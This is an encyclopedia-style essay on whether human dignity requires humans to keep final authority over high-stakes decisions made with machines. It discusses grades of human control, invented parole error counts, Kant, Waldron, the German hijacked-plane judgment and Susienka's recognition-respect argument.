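# Human dignity and human supremacy over high-stakes decisions

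## What it means for humans to have the last word

Human supremacy over high-stakes decisions means that humans hold final authority over the decisions that matter most, whatever machines advise or do. For example, a parole board may read a computer's risk score before it votes, and a parliament may let software award benefits but keep the power to repeal the law under which the software runs. Defenders of human supremacy often appeal to human dignity, the worth or standing that every person has equally and that others must respect (philosophers disagree about where that worth comes from and what it rules out). Acting on this appeal did little harm while humans also decided better than machines. Once a machine decides better, the human's extra mistakes harm somebody, such as a prisoner who stays in prison or a patient who gets the wrong drug.

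A high-stakes decision is one that gravely affects someone's life, liberty, livelihood or political standing, or that is hard to reverse. Examples include sentencing, asylum, the withdrawal of a disability benefit, a strike on a military target and the choice of a government. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, federal departments sort automated decisions into four levels, from those with "reversible and brief" effects to those with "irreversible and perpetual" ones. A machine may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

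Departments find their level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, but its score depends only partly on the stakes of the decision. Only 20 of its 65 risk questions concern the decision's effects, such as those on rights, dignity and health, and they carry 52 of the 169 points. Most of the other points depend on the project, the software and its data. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points available for precautions also takes 15 percent off its risk score. This can lower a system from 55 percent (Level III) to about 47 percent (Level II), even though the decision is just as serious for the person it affects.

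High stakes alone do not show that a human should decide. Kozlovski (2023) points out in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that people already let AI systems trade stocks, drive cars and decide who is eligible for a bank loan.

The question has become practical because public bodies now use machines in high-stakes decisions. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (Open Rights Group, October 2026) reports that two generative AI tools play a part in every British asylum decision: one summarises the applicant's interview, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about country policy. The Home Office, the ministry in charge, told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools do not (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). The US Department of Homeland Security avoids labelling AI tools high-risk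 on similar grounds, that a human reviews the output (Froude, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, 2026). South Africa's High Court found the country's automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant unconstitutional, and the government has appealed (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). British parliamentarians heard evidence of AI that profiles prisoners (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The dispute has also spread from single decisions to government as a whole. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, sees a point approaching at which key decisions across global society could pass to machines. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and Sam Altman of its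 rival OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

### Five grades of control

People who agree that humans should have the last word may have quite different arrangements in mind. Most of these fall into five grades, from the closest human involvement in individual cases to none.

1. A human decides each case. The machine may summarise, score or recommend, but nothing happens until a person has decided. US policy puts nuclear weapons here: DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a White House rule against using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use them.
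2. A human can veto each case. The machine's decision takes effect unless a person stops it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, whoever oversees a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
3. A human hears appeals. The machine decides, and a person looks at the case only if somebody complains.
4. Humans set the rules and can withdraw the mandate. No person need look at any single case, but people choose what the machine may decide and by what standard, and they can end the arrangement.
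5. Humans have no say. Nobody can overturn the machine's decision, change its rules or remove it.

Humans have case-by-case control when they decide each case or can veto each decision. They have ultimate control when they set the rules and can withdraw them. Appeals fall between the two, because a human can have the last word on any case but reviews only the contested ones. Human supremacy is compatible with all of these arrangements and ends only where humans have no say. The arrangements can also be combined. For example, a benefits office can let software decide claims, have staff hear appeals, and answer to a parliament that can scrap the software.

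Some campaigners for human control ask first for ultimate control. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, demands that humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", which leaves room for a great deal of delegation. It also asks that humans be able to override AI systems, but does not specify whether that means a veto over every decision or a power held in reserve.

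Human control over AI is usually described in terms of a loop. Ethics guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019 distinguish a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that a human in the loop takes an active part in the process, a human on the loop monitors it, and a human in command supervises at a high level and decides when and how to use the system at all. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "out of the loop" for systems that run without direct human input. This last term can be misleading, because humans keep ultimate control over a system that is out of the loop in every single case if a legislature can still abolish it. The military ethics guide *Principles into Practice* complains more generally that people who talk about "the loop" often fail to specify which loop they mean, when it can be anything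 from grand strategy to one small operation.

Terms for control are no more settled. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures that people take before or while a system runs, and uses "oversight" for policy and for review afterwards. It classes an appeal to a human as remedial oversight. It adds that oversight meant to prevent failures also needs control, because whoever detects a fault must be able to stop it. Ultimate control depends on that ability too. If the public may vote to end a machine's mandate but cannot switch the machine off or do its work without it, the public's ultimate control is only formal.

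A person who reviews each case can equally lack real control. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement; the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view of their own. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) borrows the term "quasi-automation" for a process in which a person formally decides but in effect passes on the system's answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) gives an example from Poland, where software sorted jobseekers from 2014 to 2019 into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too many cases and too little training,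 and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Such an arrangement does not support the argument that dignity requires a human decision, even if the rules formally assign the decision to a person.

### What it means to decide better

"The machine decides better" has a plain meaning where people agree on what counts as success. Either the released prisoner commits another crime or he does not, and a forecaster who is right more often is the better forecaster. Courts already use such forecasts. Predicted reoffending helps judges choose between detention and release while a case proceeds, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes. (Even here the record is incomplete. A prisoner who stays inside has no chance to show that he would have kept out of trouble.)

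What it means for humans to have the last word is much less clear when the standard itself is in dispute. If a forecast accurately puts the chance of a new offence at 30 percent, records of past cases still can't settle whether that risk justifies keeping a person locked up. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes courts that use factual predictions to make normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation, and finds that builders commonly assume a system good at predicting the facts is therefore fit to support the judgment. The gap between prediction and judgment is wider for whole societies. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise for.

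Kozlovski draws a stronger conclusion from the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone choosing between a career in music, which gives more artistic pleasure, and one in accountancy, which gives more security, may find that neither seems better. If the two were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should make accountancy the better choice, but it need not. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Kozlovski argues that in such a case there is no right answer for a machine to find. The person has to commit to one life or the other, and whoever hands that choice to a machine gives up a part in shaping who they are.

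The argument assumes that the chooser's hesitation reflects a fact about the two careers. If the chooser simply doesn't know which life would be better, a more capable judge might. The argument is also harder to apply to public decisions, because the official who commits to an answer doesn't live with it, as when a parole board resolves a hard choice about a prisoner's life. It still supports a more modest point about those decisions, which is that where values conflict, somebody has to decide how much each one counts before "better" has a definite meaning. Humans can do that without deciding each case.

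A human veto over a machine's decisions can add errors, as an invented example shows. A parole board and a machine each judge the same 1,000 prisoners. The board errs in 200 cases and the machine in 120. The government then lets the machine decide but gives the board power to overrule it, and the board does so 90 times. It corrects the machine in 30 of those cases and replaces a correct decision with a wrong one in the other 60. That leaves 120 − 30 + 60 = 150 errors. A minister can truthfully report that errors have fallen from 200 to 150, but without the board's interventions they would have fallen to 120. Anyone who defends the board's veto on grounds of dignity therefore has to argue that dignity justifies 30 extra errors.

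Real reviewers may do better or worse than this board, but in the example the 30 additional errors result from case-by-case control. A government that kept only ultimate control, by choosing the machine's standard and reserving the right to stop using it, would have 120 errors and would still be supreme. It would run other risks, such as abandoning a good machine or keeping a bad one. Appeals would produce a different pattern of errors, because a prisoner whom the machine wrongly releases is unlikely to appeal.

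So far every error has counted the same. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the errors divide as follows and that each of the board's 90 interventions changed a release to a refusal.

| Invented example, 1,000 cases | Wrongful releases | Wrongful refusals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Machine alone | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Machine, with the board able to overrule | 40 | 110 | 150 |

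The board has prevented 30 wrongful releases and caused 60 wrongful refusals. If one wrongful release is as bad as two wrongful refusals, its interventions did no net good or harm. If a wrongful release is worse than that, the board improved matters despite making more mistakes. So the machine's lower error count doesn't prove that it decides better. But this isn't enough to justify keeping the board's veto, because if the public cares that much about wrongful releases, it can have the machine adjusted to refuse more often, and the adjusted machine may well outperform the board again.

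### Requires, permits or forbids

The 30 errors have different implications under two general views about decisions. Instrumentalism is the view that only the quality of the results can justify a way of deciding. Proceduralism is the view that how people make a decision matters in itself, apart from its results. An instrumentalist who accepts the plain count of errors has no reason to keep the board's veto. A proceduralist may keep it if being judged by a fellow human is worth something to the prisoner even when the judgment is worse. But a proceduralist who also cares about results needs some answer to the question of how many errors human judgment is worth.

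Either view can support giving the last word to a human or to a machine. An instrumentalist may want a human veto because one faulty machine can repeat the same error in every prison in the country, or because the machine's good record comes from conditions that no longer hold. A proceduralist may prefer the machine if they mainly value treating like cases alike and the board is erratic. Disagreement over what counts as a good result is a bigger problem for instrumentalists, who need some measure of good results before they can compare ways of deciding. Proceduralists can reply that a fair procedure is most valuable when people cannot agree on the right result.

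Three separate theses connect dignity to human supremacy. The first is that dignity requires human supremacy, because a person is wronged when a machine has the last word over them, even if its answer is correct. The second is that dignity permits it, so humans who keep the last word wrong nobody by doing so. The third is that dignity sometimes forbids it. For example, if a parole board refuses to release a prisoner whom a machine would rightly have released, he can object that the state has sacrificed his liberty to a principle meant to honour him.

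The claim that dignity permits human supremacy is weak, because dignity presumably permits whatever it requires. The more interesting claim is that dignity permits human supremacy without requiring it, which leaves the choice to considerations such as accuracy, cost and what the public wants. The claims that dignity requires human supremacy and that dignity forbids it contradict each other only if they concern the same decision and the same grade of control. Dignity might require that a human hear a prisoner's appeal, yet forbid a doctor from overruling a machine that reads scans more reliably. Someone can also consistently hold that dignity requires humans to keep ultimate control over machines but forbids them from interfering with the machines' decisions in some kinds of case.

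## What human dignity means and what it rules out

Whether dignity requires a human to hear a prisoner's appeal depends on what dignity is, and lawmakers who invoke it rarely define it. The EU AI Act uses the word six times without defining it, as Rueda, Ausín and colleagues point out in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025). They add that people have used dignity to argue both for and against robots that care for the elderly.

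Rueda and colleagues sort the meanings of dignity into two groups. Intrinsic dignity belongs to every human being, and nobody can lose it. Status dignity varies from person to person and comes from high rank, good manners or virtue. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron combines elements of both by treating dignity as a high rank that everybody now holds. There are therefore three conceptions to compare: inherent worth, equal rank, and the dignity of conduct or office.

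### Inherent worth

The best-known account of inherent worth comes from Immanuel Kant, who contrasted dignity with price. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. An insurer can replace a stolen bicycle, but nobody can replace a dead child. Kant based this worth on the human capacity to give oneself moral rules. Because he tied it to a capacity, some philosophers argue that a machine could in principle have it too. Stahl (2023) notes in *Dignity* that, for Kant, even a vicious man has dignity, though he uses this capacity badly. Christian thinkers reach a similar conclusion, that all people have equal worth, from the belief that God created humans in his own image.

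Kant's formula of humanity turns this worth into a rule that we must always treat a human being as an end, and never merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip for reasons of his own. A kidnapper who holds the driver for ransom gives the driver's purposes no weight. The rule also forbids treating one person's survival as making up for another's death. The number of lives at stake can still matter. A lifeguard who can reach either one swimmer or a group of five doesn't use anyone by swimming to the five.

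If nobody can lose this worth, it is puzzling how a machine could threaten it. Rueda and colleagues suggest charitably reading complaints that dignity was violated as claims that somebody treated a person as if they had no dignity. Whoever makes the complaint then has to explain why the treatment counts as treating the person that way.

### Equal rank

Waldron doubts that Kant's contrast with price captures what lawyers mean by dignity. Kant's German word, *Würde*, is closer to "worth", and worth calls for a different response from rank. People protect or treasure what has worth, whereas they respect and defer to a person of rank. (Waldron allows that Kant's later writings sometimes treat dignity as a rank too, as when Kant speaks of the dignity of a citizen.)

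In Roman usage, *dignitas* was the honour and privilege of high office, and for centuries European law gave such privileges to a few. In 1606, officers in London arrested the Countess of Rutland over a debt of a thousand pounds and locked her up for about a week. The court of Star Chamber held the arrest unlawful, partly because of her dignity as a peer. The law now protects debtors of every class from such arrest. Waldron thinks the modern idea of human dignity developed the same way, as societies raised everybody to something like noble rank instead of abolishing rank.

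This rank brings definite legal entitlements. People apply the rules to their own conduct before any official steps in. In a dispute, they can present evidence and arguments to an impartial tribunal, which must address those arguments in its reasons. Those who cannot speak well for themselves get a lawyer. Any punishment must be one a person can endure while staying upright and self-possessed. In politics, the nobleman's right to a say in affairs of state has become everyone's right to vote.

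Infants and people with profound disabilities cannot argue a case or cast a vote. Waldron compares children to the heirs of a title, who will hold its rank later. The comparison fits infants better than it fits people who will never gain these abilities, and dignity understood as inherent worth covers those people more easily.

### The dignity of conduct and office

Some kinds of dignity must be earned and can be lost. Examples are the dignity of Nelson Mandela's conduct in prison and the dignity of a judge's office. According to Tamez and Symons (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, a judge acquires this dignity by appointment. Robes, rituals and public deference help to sustain it, and corruption, bias or incompetence can tarnish it. In their example, a stranger spits near a judge's feet without knowing who she is. He offends her as a person but does not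 diminish her standing as a judge.

Tamez and Symons worry that judges who only oversee a machine's outputs will give up the reasoning that earns their office respect. Their worry is mainly about the dignity of judges, which good results can outweigh, unlike the other two kinds of dignity. They consider the objection that fairer sentences and fewer people in prison would be worth some loss of judicial standing. Part of their reply is that the tools do not yet bring benefits large enough to justify the loss, but this will no longer be true if machines learn to sentence much better than judges do. They also argue that defendants must be able to question a decision, but there they are defending the defendant's rank rather than the judge's office.

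Some writers on dignity set inherent worth aside because they think technology cannot affect it. Yet they accept that handing old people over to care robots may fail to respect that worth. If so, technology is relevant to inherent worth, because it changes how institutions treat people.

### A limit that better totals cannot buy off

Lawyers can treat dignity as one value among others or as a constraint. In the first case, a large enough gain in safety, savings or accuracy outweighs it. A constraint rules out certain options however much good they would do. Stahl would give dignity precedence only in cases of extreme wrongs such as torture and slavery, and would weigh it equally with other values in debates about AI. The Supreme Court of Canada stopped using dignity as its test for discrimination in 2008 because it found the notion abstract and hard to apply. German law treats dignity as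 a constraint. Article 1 of the constitution, the Basic Law, makes it inviolable. Parliament may restrict even the right to life by statute, but no such statute may infringe dignity.

The best-known application is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a scare in 2003 when an armed man in a hijacked aircraft threatened to crash into a tower in Frankfurt, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that somebody was about to use to kill people, if nothing else could stop it. Six people challenged the section, arguing that they flew often and might be on such a plane. The court declared the section void, both because the Basic Law does not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief and because the section violated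 human dignity.

1. Every person has dignity, whatever their condition and however long they have left to live.
2. The state may therefore not treat anyone as a mere object, in a way that denies their standing as a subject with rights.
3. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless, and a state that shoots them down kills them as a means to save others.
4. Parliament may therefore not authorise the state to do so, even to protect other people's lives.

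The same reasoning allows the air force to shoot down a plane that carries only attackers. They chose their course and could abandon it, so the state treats them as responsible for what they do.

A hypothetical case shows how strict this is. Suppose a hijacked plane carries 150 passengers and crew towards a tower with 1,000 people inside. If nobody shoots it down, 1,150 innocent people die. If the air force shoots it down over open country, 150 die, and they would have died a few minutes later anyway. The court answered this kind of argument by saying that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and that officials could seldom be sure the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the court that people can generally only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end.

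The court rejected four other defences of the law. It held that boarding a plane is not consent to being shot down. Nor are the people on board part of the weapon, and to say so treats them as things. The court left open whether citizens have any duty to sacrifice their lives for the community, but said such a duty could apply only to attacks aimed at destroying the state and its legal order. Finally, the state must protect the people in the tower, but it may use only constitutional means.

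Waldron calls the decision admirable and brave, and possibly right, but he thinks it departs from much of what "dignity" usually means. A more damaging objection is that shooting down the plane does not use the passengers as a means, because their deaths do not help anybody in the tower. The air force would shoot just as readily if the plane carried no passengers, whereas a kidnapper needs his victim. Defenders of the judgment can answer that the state still disposes of the passengers' lives without asking them. But the same is true of any bystander whom the police knowingly kill in stopping an attack, so this answer relies on a much broader ban on killing the innocent rather than on the special wrong of using people.

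The people in the tower have dignity too, and under the ruling the state may have to let them die. Lepsius, in a commentary on the judgment, describes the issue as whether security concerns may override the lives of individuals, but for the people in the tower, security means their own lives. The court reasoned that the state must never itself violate dignity but has wide discretion over how to protect people from others. Anyone who thinks a state is as responsible for the deaths it allows as for those it causes will reject that distinction. The court did not decide how the criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway.

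The court counted the uncertainty against the law, but better forecasting would not have saved it, because the court's main objection applies equally to passengers who are certain to die. The Act let only the defence minister or a deputy give the order, so a human would have decided every case, but the law still violated dignity. The judgment limits what the state may do to people, whether a human or a machine makes the decision, and a machine that refused to shoot would comply with it.

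### Whether dignity adds anything

Rueda and colleagues complain that dignity is often a slogan or a stand-in for more precise concerns such as equality, autonomy or undue harm. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin went further in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, calling dignity "a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. She held that medical ethics could drop it without losing any content.

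Her claim suggests that we can test an argument by deleting the word "dignity" and seeing whether anything is missing. Stahl discusses Ibrahim Diallo, who lost his job in Los Angeles in 2017 after somebody failed to approve an action in an automated system. The system cut off his access, security staff escorted him out "like a thief", and his manager needed three weeks to find the cause. Saying that he lost his dignity adds nothing to the argument, since it is already obvious that nobody should lose a job over a mistake made by a system that his own manager can't understand.

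Macklin's critics reply with cases in which dignity is at stake but autonomy is not violated. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues that if dignity were only autonomy, voluntary slavery would not offend it. The philosopher Linda Barclay, whose reply BioEdge reports, points to patients whom others treat as social inferiors. A nurse could obtain proper consent for every procedure and still condescend to the patient. *Dignity as recognition respect* defends the dignity of infants, who cannot yet make autonomous choices.

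These cases show that dignity is more than autonomy. But Macklin also mentioned respect for persons, and the condescending nurse fails to respect a person. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, finds that some of her critics argued against a position she didn't hold, while others made a strong case that the concept of dignity is more useful than she allowed.

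The hijacked plane is a harder test of Macklin's claim that lawyers could do without the word "dignity". If the court had cared only about preserving autonomy, it would have had to consider that the people in the tower would lose theirs too, and that they might outnumber the passengers. It needed a rule against killing some people to save others. Macklin could call that rule "respect for persons", and it would protect the passengers equally well. So she may be right about the word, but lawyers would still need the rule. Anyone who gives up the word also has to specify which rule they mean, because the three conceptions of dignity supply different ones.

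### Three cases

Suppose the correct sentence for an offender is three years. In one case, a machine reads his file and imposes three years without hearing him. In another, a human judge cuts him off, mocks the way he talks and imposes three years. In a third case, two patients need the only available liver, their doctors find no medical reason to prefer either, and the hospital draws lots.

| | Correct sentence from a machine | Correct sentence from a contemptuous judge | Lottery for a liver |
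|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent worth | No clear wrong | Wrongs the offender | No wrong |
| Equal rank | Wrongs the offender, for want of a hearing | Wrongs the offender, because the hearing is a sham | No wrong, if the rules are open and the chances equal |
| Conduct or office | Lowers the standing of judges | Disgraces the judge | No wrong, if staff conduct it seriously |

The offender's inherent worth gives no clear reason to object to the machine's sentence. He is punished for what he did, and the German court thought that holding attackers responsible was consistent with their dignity. One could object that the machine judges him by what similar people have done, and *A human right to assisted dying?* reports a list of dignity violations that includes reducing people to members of a group. But human judges can rely on the same statistics, and a machine can apply a fixed sentencing rule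 without using any. This conclusion would change if only another person could give him what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is giving his standing as a person its due weight.

If dignity means equal rank, the machine's sentence violates it, because the offender never had a chance to put his case. Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, similarly sees machine risk assessment in criminal justice as a threat to the kind of dignity that depends on due process. But a machine might be able to remedy this without a human, by taking the offender's evidence and responding to each of his arguments in its reasons. It's unclear whether that would amount to hearing him, but he'd have more of what Waldron describes than he gets from the contemptuous judge.

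That judge fails to respect dignity on every conception of it, even though he is human and his sentence is correct. He treats the offender as beneath notice, denies him a real hearing and degrades his own office. Such behaviour is plausible. Tamez and Symons recall that the American appellate judge Richard Posner retired partly because he was unhappy with the disdain that judges, including some of his colleagues, showed for people who represented themselves. A human decision is therefore not enough to secure dignity, and a law that requires one must also set standards for the person who makes it.

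The lottery seems compatible with all three conceptions, even though nobody decides who lives and a draw cannot listen, give reasons or respect anybody. It does not rate one life above the other, and it gives people of equal rank an equal chance. Doctors may owe their standing to their judgment, but here their judgment gives them no further basis for choosing. Only the manner of the draw could offend, for example if a surgeon tossed a coin at the bedside and joked about it.

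The verdicts are harder to reach if the liver would give one patient twenty more years and the other five. The German court held that dignity protects people equally however long they have left to live, which might suggest that the hospital should still draw lots. But the court was ruling on killing by the state, and a hospital that favors the patient who would live longer does not use anyone, just as the lifeguard does not. Dignity as inherent worth seems to permit either policy. Dignity as equal rank fits the lottery better, although a hospital could tell both patients its rule in advance and let them dispute how it was applied to them.

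Anyone who thinks that inherent worth requires a human to make every decision about life and death has to explain why a hospital may leave such a decision to a lottery but not to a more accurate machine. Replying that a machine, unlike a lottery, ranks people would be an objection to ranking, which doctors also do when they choose between patients. The hospital does, however, keep ultimate control over the lottery.

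The conceptions therefore differ on whether dignity requires human supremacy. Inherent worth limits what anyone may do to a person but leaves open who decides within those limits, unless being decided on by a machine is itself a way of being treated as an object. Equal rank requires that people get a hearing, reasons and a say in government. It could allow machines to decide individual cases if they can provide the hearing and the reasons, but it counts strongly against a government in which people have no say. The dignity of office favours keeping judges and doctors in charge until the benefits of replacing them are large enough to outweigh it. So someone who opposes machine sentencing in the name of dignity may be defending the prisoner's worth, his right to a hearing or the judge's standing. A right of appeal to a human would largely meet the demand for a hearing, but it would do much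 less to protect the standing of judges, who would see only the cases that someone contests.

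## Whether being judged or killed by a machine denies a person respect

An offender who gets exactly the sentence he deserves from a machine may still have a complaint if only another person can show respect for his worth. The philosopher Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that only a person can. She writes about judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people they decide about. She thinks that a defendant who receives a life sentence, for example, or a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will do to that particular life. In her view, a machine's decision would be an injustice even if human experts agreed with it.

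### The argument from recognition

Susienka builds on a distinction that Stephen Darwall drew in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, which people can earn more or less of. Recognition respect means taking some fact properly into account when deciding what to do. When that fact is that someone is a person, everyone has an equal claim to this respect. A judge can therefore despise a fraudster's character and still respect him as a person, by requiring a good reason before she takes away his liberty.

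Susienka's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions that alter the course of someone's life must show that person recognition respect.
2. Recognition respect requires a moral agent who owns the decision, or in her phrase bears its moral weight.
3. AI systems cannot own a decision in this way.
4. So a machine that alone decides such a matter leaves the person without recognition respect, and this wrongs the person even if the decision is correct.

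Bearing the moral weight of a decision about someone means endorsing it as one's own, knowing what it means for that particular person. It also involves feeling, and Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about somebody else "ought not leave us cold". Her concern differs from the more familiar one about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine makes a mistake and nobody can fairly be blamed. A law that made the operator liable for every mistake might partly close a responsibility gap, but it would not help the person in Susienka's cases, where nobody has made a mistake.

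Susienka doesn't treat the wrong as absolute. She accepts that people might reasonably conclude that a machine is the best option available, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. She would also let someone have an AI judge if they wanted one, perhaps because they had met repeated prejudice from human officials. The German court that ruled on hijacked planes didn't allow this kind of weighing. Allowing it makes her conclusion easier to accept, but it leaves open how many wrong decisions people should accept for the sake of recognition, which she would leave to public deliberation.

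### Lotteries and tired judges

The first premise is hard to reconcile with a hospital that draws lots for a liver. Nobody chooses which patient goes without, so nobody can bear the weight of choosing. If the lottery still respects the patient who loses, that must be because the doctors considered her case and took responsibility for drawing lots. Doctors could take responsibility for using a machine in much the same way. Susienka could answer that doctors turn to a lottery when their judgement can't settle the matter, whereas they would use the machine instead of their judgement. But this difference suggests that the wrong lies in a human's refusal to judge when judging was possible, not in the mere absence of a human from the last step.

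The second premise goes beyond Darwall's definition. If officials designed a machine never to lengthen a sentence for convenience, they would have taken the defendant's standing into account, and the machine would apply their rule in every case. Susienka adds that recognition means being seen by someone else and taken seriously as a moral equal. Darwall's later book, *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), gives her some support, because it ties respect to the authority people have to make claims on one another. A defendant can make claims on a judge, or on the officials who run a program, but not on the program itself.

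It is also doubtful that human decision-makers usually meet her standard. Suppose a judge has six hours to hear 90 bail cases, or four minutes for each. By mid-afternoon she is tired, and she sends a man to jail until his trial without looking up from his file. If recognition requires her to feel the weight of what she is doing, she denies it to him just as a machine would, and the argument gives him no reason to prefer her. It might even support letting a machine decide the 80 simplest cases, so that she could spend 36 minutes on each of the other ten.

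Susienka could say instead that the judge owes the man recognition and has failed to give it. He can reproach her, she can feel ashamed, and a higher court can tell her to do better. A machine never owed him anything, so he cannot reproach it in the same way. This version explains why people resent a contemptuous judge more than a faulty program. But it gives the man only somebody to blame for the lack of recognition, and he might gladly give that up for a better chance of going home.

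### Endorsing the machine's answer

Susienka describes an apparent solution in which a machine may propose a treatment or a prison sentence, so long as a human takes on the further responsibility of endorsing it for the particular person. For example, a doctor's software might recommend ending a patient's chemotherapy. She reads his notes, accepts the recommendation because she knows the software is more accurate than she is in such cases, and then tells him in person what she has decided and why. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests and senior colleagues in this way, and few people think they abandon their patients by doing so.

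Susienka doubts that endorsement would usually mean much. She expects psychological and institutional pressure to stop people from overriding the machine, particularly where an employer bought it to save time. She quotes Karen Yeung's 2019 study for the Council of Europe, which warned that people in the loop may become "moral crumple zones" who mainly absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. These predictions about behavior could prove wrong in a hospital or court that gave reviewers enough time.

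Conscientious parole board members who are willing to overrule the machine can take responsibility for each decision, but if they are less accurate than it is, they add mistakes, as the board did in the invented example. If they resolve never to overrule it, they avoid those mistakes, but a prisoner can fairly ask what purpose their signature serves. The board could instead intervene only when it knows something the machine did not, such as a job offer that arrived after the prisoner's file closed. It would then have a real reason to read every file, though it would seldom need to change the machine's answer.

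A minister might try to take responsibility for a thousand such decisions at once, declaring that she chose the machine, knows that it will wrongly keep some people in prison, and answers for every one of them. Susienka would probably find this too remote. She thinks recognition fails when responsibility spreads so widely that nobody feels it, and she wants the decision-maker to see the particular defendant. If she is right, ultimate control is not enough to respect the people a machine decides about. Letting them appeal to a human might be enough. A prisoner could then ask for recognition or accept the machine's answer, much as Susienka would let people choose an AI judge.

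### Whether the insult is a convention

Many insults depend on custom. Whether it is rude to wear a hat indoors or dismiss an employee by text message varies by place and may change within a generation. Deliberately ignoring who someone is can even come to express respect. Universities hide candidates' names from examiners to protect candidates from favouritism, and few candidates complain of not being recognised as individuals. People who expect prejudice from human judges may come to see being judged by a machine in the same way.

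Susienka would deny that custom alone explains the wrong. She says that sending everybody to an AI court would treat people alike, but no judge would recognise any of them as a human being of equal worth. She adds that feeling recognised would not be enough, because people already form attachments to chatbots and might wrongly believe that a machine recognises them.

This answer means no survey of defendants could refute her, but it makes the wrong harder to explain. A defendant might receive a correct sentence, understand the reasons for it and be content that a machine decided. He would have lost nothing that he can notice or that he wants. A man whose friends secretly despise him suffers a loss of this kind. But he expected friendship from them, and it is less obvious that people expect anything similar from a court. If they do, the expectation may itself be a custom.

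The part of the insult that comes from custom is easier to understand, and it gives governments a reason to be careful for as long as the custom lasts. This insult would also depend on who is judged by machines. If citizens had a human judge and asylum seekers did not, the asylum seekers could complain that the state had ranked them lower, whatever people thought of machines in general.

### Whether a machine could become the right kind of agent

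Susienka accepts that many AI systems are rudimentary agents, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she says they lack self-consciousness, emotions, a body like ours and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. She draws on Robert Sparrow, who holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it. She also cites Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who hold that moral judgement requires capacities such as moral imagination or moral experience, which robots cannot have even in principle.

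It is hard to show that a machine could never give a person the respect they are due. Philosophers have no agreed test for consciousness, so they can't use one to rule out every future machine. Shared vulnerability is easier to examine, but it is a loose requirement. A judge may run no realistic risk of prison, and a young doctor may never have been seriously ill, but both can suffer and will die, like the people they judge or treat. A machine might meet that standard if it could suffer, but reasoning well would not be enough.

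Susienka also asks whether, even if an AI system could bear moral weight, humans should pass their responsibility to an agent without the obligations that humans have to each other. But a judge acquires her duties to defendants by appointment, and some small states appoint judges from abroad. If an AI system were a moral agent, a state could presumably appoint it too. Anyone who still insisted that judges must be human, or must be members of the community, would need a reason other than the defendant's claim to recognition.

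### Being treated as a type

Susienka also objects to how machines reach their conclusions. She says she would be judged by her postcode, her parents' actions and the statistics of people who resemble her in a few respects, when she deserves "a judgment about my case". This objection does not depend on whether AI systems are moral agents, since it could also apply to a clerk who added up a risk score by hand.

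She supports it by claiming that probability gives no information about any individual case, which goes too far. A patient deciding whether to have an operation can use the fact that it kills one person in 100, and she might choose differently if it killed half. Human experts rely on the same sort of knowledge. A doctor expects a drug to work because it worked for earlier patients, and a parole board member who distrusts a prisoner's promise is probably remembering other prisoners. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that people can't make decisions without generalising.

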